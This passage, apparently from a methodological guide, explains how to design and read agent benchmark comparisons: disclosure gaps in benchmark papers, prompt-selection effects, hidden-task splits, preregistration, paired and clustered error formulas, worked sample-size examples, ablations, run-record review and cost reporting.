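Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their resource settings. Repeated runs are just as important, because ordinary variation between runs can produce leads of this size. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run chosen.

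### Details missing from published results

Readers can allow for these effects only if evaluators publish the details. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four static ones, in which a model answers questions or writes short programs. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five areas and averaged the scores.

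| Area | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness, tools, stopping rule and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings, date and number of attempts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models. None identified its software environment by a digest, a fingerprint that changes whenever the contents change. Some gave only a label, which a developer can later attach to different software.

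The comparison between the two groups is less reliable than the individual findings. One person did all the scoring, in a single pass, and scored two of the agent papers from only their abstracts and code repositories. The cost scores also seem inconsistent. One static paper received full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while the SWE-bench paper received zero although it reported the same kind of information. A gap remains when the cost and harness areas are excluded, with averages of 0.48 and 0.71. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness area lowered the agent papers' average, but by their own scores it raised the average slightly.

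Two scores for Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot launched in 2026, show why such details matter. According to msukhareva, who writes the newsletter *AI Realist*, K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Moonshot's own harness at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis measured 85.0% in a different harness. A reader would need to know that both tests used the same reasoning setting, time and memory limits, internet access and treatment of crashed runs before attributing the 3.3-point gap to the harness. The reader would also need to know the number of attempts, because margins of error like those on the official leaderboard could account for the whole gap.

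Moonshot's comparison gives K3's score in Moonshot's harness but each rival model's best score across several harnesses. Choosing the best score inflates the rivals' results, and readers cannot estimate by how much without knowing how many harnesses were used and what each rival scored in each one.

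## How to design a test that separates the sources of a gain

A published score seldom allows a reader to tell how much of a gain came from the model, the prompt or luck. The developer can find out by planning the test before seeing its results. The procedure has nine steps, each of which guards against a particular mistake:

1. State the claim.
2. Split the tasks by topic or repository, and keep one part hidden.
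3. Log every variant tried on the visible tasks.
4. Tune the old and new models with equal effort.
5. Freeze the agents and the rule for judging the result.
6. Run both agents on the hidden tasks, compare them task by task, and repeat the runs.
7. Remove parts of the prompt to find out what works.
8. Read the run records.
9. Report the cost.

### The claim, the split and the log

A usable claim might be: "With the same model and tools, prompt B solves at least 3 points more Python repair tasks than prompt A, at no more than 10% extra cost." This specifies what may differ between the agents, how large a gain matters and which tasks the result should cover. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also starts with the evaluator's goal. It recommends grading every model the same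 way but choosing the prompt to suit that goal. An evaluator who wants to know whether one prompt beats another should hold everything else constant, while one who wants to know the most a model can do may have to adapt the prompt to that model. The guidance is mainly about models that answer questions, though the Network expects much of it to apply to agents.

A gain from a prompt may not carry over to other kinds of task. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), optimised prompts gained 7.1 points on the kind of task they were written for and lost 0.3 on four others. Results from a hidden set of Python repairs therefore support a claim about Python repairs but few claims about other tasks.

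Each repository or topic should go entirely to one side of the split. If tasks from one project are on both sides, a prompt that describes that project's conventions will raise scores on the hidden tasks too, and the gain will look general. The split can be awkward when one project dominates. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* lists a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified in which 50 tasks come from the web framework Django. Whichever side receives Django will mostly measure repairs to Django, so capping the number of tasks per project may be better.

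The log should record each variant, the reason for it and its score, including variants abandoned after a few runs. Without the number of variants, nobody can estimate the selection effect. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models are swayed by an irrelevant number (the anchoring effect) under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis. The estimated effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing among them. Benchmarks with a hidden test set are less exposed to this problem than her behavioural experiments, which have none, but her remedy of disclosing how many prompts were tried before the final one still applies.

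### Equal tuning

If the new model gets a month of prompt work and the old one keeps its original prompt, the comparison mixes the effect of the prompt with that of the model. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) optimised the instructions separately for each of five models on eight datasets. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the model rankings before and after optimisation was only 0.23. They ran each optimisation once, so noise probably caused some of the changes in rank.

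*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared six models on seven benchmarks with five ways of prompting. With the default prompt, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about 6 points on average. With each model's best prompt, the lead was about 3 points. On one benchmark, though, the gap between the top two models widened from 0.6 to 4.3 points, so equal tuning does not always narrow the gap. Aali and colleagues also picked each model's best prompt by its test score, which inflates the results slightly. Both studies used questions and short tasks rather than agents, but there is no obvious reason for agents to be less sensitive to prompts.

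The test should define equal effort. The protocol in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), which compares ways for agents to learn from experience, gives every method the same model and tools, the same number of training episodes, the same number of attempts to update itself, and the same access to a checker. Methods that need more go in a separate table. When comparing two models, equal effort means the same visible tasks, the same optimiser or engineer, and the same number of variants and runs, though the resulting prompts may differ. If one model costs more per run, the developer should state whether the number of runs or the spending was held equal.

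### Freezing the agents and the rule

The developer fixes the prompts, model versions, tools, limits, tasks, number of runs and method of analysis before anyone runs a hidden task. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to adjust the setup after a disappointing result, and tasks that have guided an adjustment are no longer hidden.

*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) computed a digital fingerprint of its plan and of every script, and its analysis program stops if a file no longer matches. However, only a private repository records when the plan was frozen, which a public registry would solve. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a stricter method. The study publicly registered its protocol on 25 March 2026 and then applied it to models released after that date, so the analysis could not have been run beforehand. A prompt developer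 could similarly freeze two prompts and test them on software issues that users report afterwards.

The decision rule should allow three verdicts, because failing to confirm a gain does not refute it. One such rule confirms the gain if the 95% interval lies above zero, rejects it if the whole interval lies below the smallest gain that matters, and otherwise calls the result inconclusive. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a design with several agents scored 6.5 points higher than a single agent with a similar token budget. With a sample of 40, the result was inconclusive under the rule fixed in advance. Without such a rule, the difference could easily have been reported as an improvement.

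The rule must also specify when to stop. Someone who checks the result after every batch and stops once it looks significant will find too many false gains. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated that a test that allows continuous checking needed about 2.15 times as many questions on one large benchmark. A single analysis at a fixed size, as in Nguyen's screen-and-confirm tests, needs fewer questions. If the same hidden tasks must be reused for many rounds, a mechanism such as the Ladder can limit what each round reveals.

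### Paired and clustered errors

Two agents tend to succeed on the same easy tasks and fail on the same hard ones. Comparing them task by task removes this shared variation. For each task i, let dᵢ be 1 if only the new agent solves it, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if the outcomes match. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the average difference d̄ as

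SE = √( Var(d)/n ).

If the new agent alone solves b of the n tasks and the old agent alone solves c, then the mean difference per task is d̄ = (b − c)/n, and the variance of the differences is very nearly (b + c)/n − d̄².

This formula assumes independent tasks. Tasks from one repository often gain or lose together, and for these Miller adds up the deviations within each cluster g before squaring them:

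SE = (1/n) · √( Σ_g [ Σ_{i in g} (dᵢ − d̄) ]² ).

When questions come in related groups, a model's scores on them can deviate in the same direction, and these deviations reinforce each other. On three such sets of questions, Miller found that clustered standard errors for a model's score were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times the ordinary ones.

Repeated runs of one task also form a cluster. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office agents, repeated runs of a task had a correlation of 0.48. At that correlation, five runs of one task give as much information about an agent's overall score as 1.7 runs of separate tasks. Treating 300 tasks with five runs each as 1,500 independent results would therefore make the interval far too narrow. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reports that intervals computed over runs were typically about 1.5 times narrower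 than those computed over tasks. A simple solution is to average each task's runs first and use the averages in the formulas above.

To plan the size of a test, Miller gives

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the smallest gain the test should detect. The z terms are 1.96 for a 5% false-positive rate and 0.84 for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size δ). ω² is the variance across tasks in the true difference between the agents. σ_A² and σ_B² are the agents' run-to-run variances, and K_A and K_B are their numbers of runs per task. With one run each, the bracket equals Var(d).

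### A 10-point lead on visible tasks

Suppose a developer logged 20 variants of a prompt, and the one chosen beats the old prompt by 10 points on 100 visible tasks. According to the earlier table, if all the prompts were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the best of the 20 would still lead by about 5 points. Selection alone could therefore account for about half of the lead.

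The developer now runs both prompts once on 300 hidden tasks. Only the new prompt solves 21 of them, only the old one solves 12, and the outcomes match on the other 267. The gain is (21 − 12)/300, or 3.0 points. The average squared difference is 33/300 = 0.11, and subtracting 0.03² leaves a variance of 0.1091. The standard error is

√( 0.1091/300 ) = 0.019, or 1.9 points.

The 95% interval is 3.0 ± 1.96 × 1.9, which runs from about −0.7 to +6.7 points.

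Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such intervals, which are based on the normal distribution, understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred tasks. A test of 300 tasks is near that boundary, so it is sensible to check the result with an exact test. If each of the 33 tasks on which the two prompts' results differed were equally likely to favour either prompt, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 12 would occur 16% of the time. The gain is therefore not significant under the exact test either.

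The interval excludes 10 points, so part of the visible lead most likely did not transfer, provided the two sets are similar in kind and difficulty. The interval includes both zero and the 3 points the developer cares about, so the verdict is "inconclusive". The developer may still reasonably adopt the prompt if it costs no more, since the best estimate is a 3-point gain, but would need more evidence to publish it as a confirmed improvement.

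Pairing has already made the estimate much more precise. If both prompts solve about half of the tasks, an unpaired analysis of the same results would give a standard error of 4.1 points and an interval from −5 to +11.

Detecting a true gain of 3 points with 80% power requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1091 / 0.03² ≈ 950 tasks.

With 300 tasks, a paired test has about a 35% chance of detecting a 3-point gain, and the smallest gain it can detect with 80% power is 5.3 points. An unpaired test would need about 4,400 tasks to detect a 3-point gain with that power. Kotawala found a smaller advantage for pairing in 40 comparisons of language models, with a median factor of 2.15. Pairing should help more here, because two prompts for one model usually agree on more tasks than two different models do.

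The 3 points in the calculation should be the smallest gain worth having, chosen in advance. They match the observed gain in this example only by coincidence. The variance can be estimated from a pilot on visible tasks.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) gives a much smaller number, 280 tasks, for the same gain and power. That figure assumes the new agent never fails a task the old one solved. Here 12 tasks got worse, so 950 is the appropriate figure. Many agent benchmarks have about 60 tasks. Even if no task gets worse, a test of that size cannot reach significance unless at least six tasks improve, a gain of 10 points.

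### Repeats and clusters in the same example

Repeating runs reduces only the part of the error that comes from the agents' variation between runs. Suppose this variation accounts for half of the variance of 0.1091. With five runs of each prompt on every task, the variance falls to 0.065, the standard error to 1.5 points and the required number of tasks to about 570. But running 570 tasks five times with each of two prompts takes 5,700 runs, while running 950 tasks once with each prompt takes 1,900. It is therefore better to spend money on new tasks, and to repeat runs when no more tasks are available, as is often the case on public benchmarks.

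To measure the run-to-run variation, the developer can run the old prompt twice and count the tasks whose result changes. If that count is also about 33 of 300, nearly all the disagreement between the prompts could be noise, and repeated runs will help more than in the example.

Clustering works in the opposite direction. For clusters of equal size, the variance grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect,

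DE = 1 + (m − 1) · ICC,

where m is the number of tasks per cluster and ICC is the correlation between the differences dᵢ within a cluster. If the 300 tasks come from 30 repositories with 10 tasks each, and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The standard error rises from 1.9 to 2.6 points and the interval widens to −2.2 to +8.2. Detecting 3 points would take about 1,800 tasks at 10 per repository. Extra tasks from the same 30 repositories would help much less, since even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 1.9 points. The developer needs more repositories.

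Even a very small correlation between questions in the same cluster can matter when clusters are large. Kotawala examined neighbouring models among the top ten on MMLU-Pro, whose 12,032 questions fall into 14 subjects. One model led the next by 6.6 points, a gap that would take only 432 independent questions to detect. The correlation within subjects was just 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, it raised the requirement to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. These estimates are uncertain because there are only 14 subjects. Still, the example suggests caution about relying on a large number of tasks from a few sources.

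### Finding out what worked

Once a gain is confirmed, the developer can find which parts of the prompt produced it by removing one part at a time and testing the rest. In the results of Aali and colleagues, averaged over their models and benchmarks, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2%. Two automatic optimisers, which also selected worked examples, raised it to only 66.3%. Anyone who compared only the default and optimised prompts would have credited the optimiser with the whole gain, when one simple instruction could supply almost all of it.

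It makes sense to first remove text that names particular tasks, files or answers, since that text cannot help elsewhere. Removing whole blocks, such as all the advice on testing, is then more informative than removing single sentences, because a sentence worth half a point has an effect too small to detect in a test with a standard error of 1.9 points. Each block is also a separate comparison, and testing five blocks at a combined false-positive rate of 5% takes about 50% more tasks than testing one. Two blocks may give the same advice, so that removing either one alone changes nothing, which the developer can check by removing both.

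The developer should run these trials on visible tasks or on another set of unused tasks. If the developer shortens the prompt after seeing its results on the hidden tasks, those tasks no longer provide an independent test of the shorter prompt.

### Reading the run records

In the worked example, the two prompts gave different results on only 33 tasks, so someone can read all 66 runs. They should look for answers found online, crashes, time-outs and work that never reached the grader. If the agent with the new prompt had copied a published fix in 5 of its 21 wins, counting those runs as failures would leave 16 wins against 12 losses and a gain of 1.3 points. The plan should define in advance what disqualifies a run, and the person checking the runs should not know which prompt produced each one, because it is easy to be stricter with results one dislikes. A sample of runs from the other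 267 tasks is also worth reading, because an agent may have copied a fix on tasks that both agents solved.

The records can also show how a harness changed the way a model worked. Nadgir and colleagues found that when Opus 4.6 ran on CORE-Bench, 31% of its answers in CORE-Agent came from reading a figure as an image, compared with 3% in Claude Code. CORE-Agent scored higher than Claude Code with this model, although reading figures had looked like a weakness in GPT-5.4's runs. A difference in method suggests an explanation for a gain, but the developer has to test it by changing that method alone.

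### Cost, and what the same money would buy

The report should give the tokens, money and time each agent uses per task, and list the cost of searching for the prompt separately. If the new prompt adds 20 cents per task and solves nine more tasks out of 300, the extra $60 comes to about $6.70 per additional solution.

When a new prompt makes an agent work longer, the old prompt should receive the same budget, for example as retries, because it might then do equally well. *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites mathematical models of planning and scheduling problems so that they run faster. The agent improved an average of 102.8 of 150 test cases. A simple baseline, which asked the same language model for five independent versions and kept the best valid one, improved 101. The agent's total varied by 6.4 between runs, so there was no detectable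 difference. If the agent had been compared with a single attempt, the benefit of having several attempts would have been attributed to its feedback loop.

### Splitting an 18-point rise

In the second example, a developer releases a new model with a tuned prompt and reports that the pair scores 68%, up from 50% for the old model with its plain prompt. To find the sources of the 18-point gain, the developer uses a crossed design, running both models with both prompts on visible and hidden tasks.

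| Agent | Visible tasks | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, plain prompt | 50% | 49% |
| Old model, tuned prompt | 60% | 52% |
| New model, plain prompt | 62% | 61% |
| New model, tuned prompt | 68% | 64% |

On the hidden tasks, the new model adds 12 points with either prompt: 61 − 49 and 64 − 52. The tuned prompt adds 3 points to either model: 52 − 49 and 64 − 61. Together they raise the hidden score by 15 points, from 49% to 64%. The remaining 3 points of the headline rise appear only on the visible tasks:

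18 = 12 (model) + 3 (prompt) + 3 (visible tasks only).

The last part comes from the tuning. With the plain prompt, the new model leads by 12 points on both visible and hidden tasks, so its advantage transfers completely. The tuned prompt raises the new model's score by 6 points on visible tasks and 3 on hidden ones, so 3 points did not transfer. It raises the old model's score by 10 points on visible tasks and 3 on hidden ones, so 7 did not transfer. The old model's loss may be larger because the developer wrote the prompt while reading that model's failures.

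The visible scores alone would have been misleading. Depending on which two scores are compared, the model appears to add 8 to 12 points and the prompt 6 to 10. Testing the tuned prompt only on the old model would have suggested that more than half of the 18 points came from prompt work.

The gain in the hidden results can be split between the model and the prompt because the prompt helps both models equally. If it had added 3 points to the old model and only 1 to the new one, the gain from the new model would be 12 points with the plain prompt and 10 with the tuned one. There would be no single correct split, and the developer should report both figures. For harnesses, *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) found that adding separate effects for the model and the harness predicted the scores of untested pairs to within 4 to 7 points. That is accurate enough for a rough forecast but not for isolating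 a 3-point effect, so the developer should run all four combinations of model and harness.

Each part of the split also needs a confidence interval. If there are 100 visible and 300 hidden tasks, and the prompts disagree as often as in the first example, the 3-point gain found only on visible tasks has a standard error of about 3.8 points. The 3-point gain from the prompt has a standard error of 1.9 points for each model. In a test of this size, a 12-point gain from the model would be clear, but neither 3-point gain would be.

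### Why more tasks need not make a ranking reliable

More tasks narrow the interval for a particular agent, but they may add little to a claim about the model inside it. Hardy and colleagues make this precise in their October 2026 study of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They define the reliability of a model ranking as

R = σ²_M / ( σ²_M + σ²_TM/n + σ²_MH/h + σ²_e/(nh) ),

with n tasks, h harnesses and the same variances as in their measure of agreement between harnesses. The number of tasks does not appear under σ²_MH, the interaction between model and harness, so more tasks cannot reduce that term.

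Suppose σ²_M and σ²_MH are both 1, σ²_TM is 2 and σ²_e is 3.3. With 50 tasks and one harness, reliability is 0.47. Increasing the number of tasks to 500 raises it only to 0.50. Running the original 50 tasks in four harnesses raises it to 0.77, with fewer than half as many runs as 500 tasks in one harness.

The leaderboard data show the same pattern. On Online Mind2Web, the estimated reliability of the model ranking was 0.148, and an unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models and from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete systems. The figures for systems are higher partly because differences between harnesses count as real differences when systems are ranked. The agents also vary widely in strength, so these figures do not mean that the leaderboard can separate agents close in rank.

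Variety also helps when the claim is about agent work in general. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would be enough for a reliability of 0.71, at a projected cost of $8,144, or 83% less than the full set. The dollar figure may be too high, because they took prices from the leaderboard's dashboard, where Liu found that many costs had been counted twice. To check their pooled estimates, they compared them with rankings on four other benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of scores, though each comparison included only 6 to 20 models.

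The developer in the second example could therefore settle whether the tuned prompt helps in this harness by using 950 hidden tasks. They should repeat the comparison in other harnesses and on other kinds of work before claiming that the new model is better in general.

### When only a published score is available

Most readers cannot run any of these tests, but they can still check a few things:

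- List what differed between the two entries: model, prompt, harness version, reasoning setting and number of attempts. If several differ, the lead belongs to the whole system.
- Compare the lead with chance. For single runs and scores near 80%, two independent results must differ by about 12 points on 89 tasks, or 5 points on 500, to be significant. If the organisers publish results for each task, count the tasks that only one agent solved and use the paired formula instead.
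- Find out whether the developer could see the tasks while tuning, and how many variants they tried. If they do not give a number, a small lead is weak evidence.
- Check whether the rival had an equally well-tuned prompt or only a default one.
- Look for the cost per task, and ask what the cheaper agent could do with the same budget.
- Look for the same two agents on private or newer tasks. A lead that appears there too is much harder to explain by tuning.
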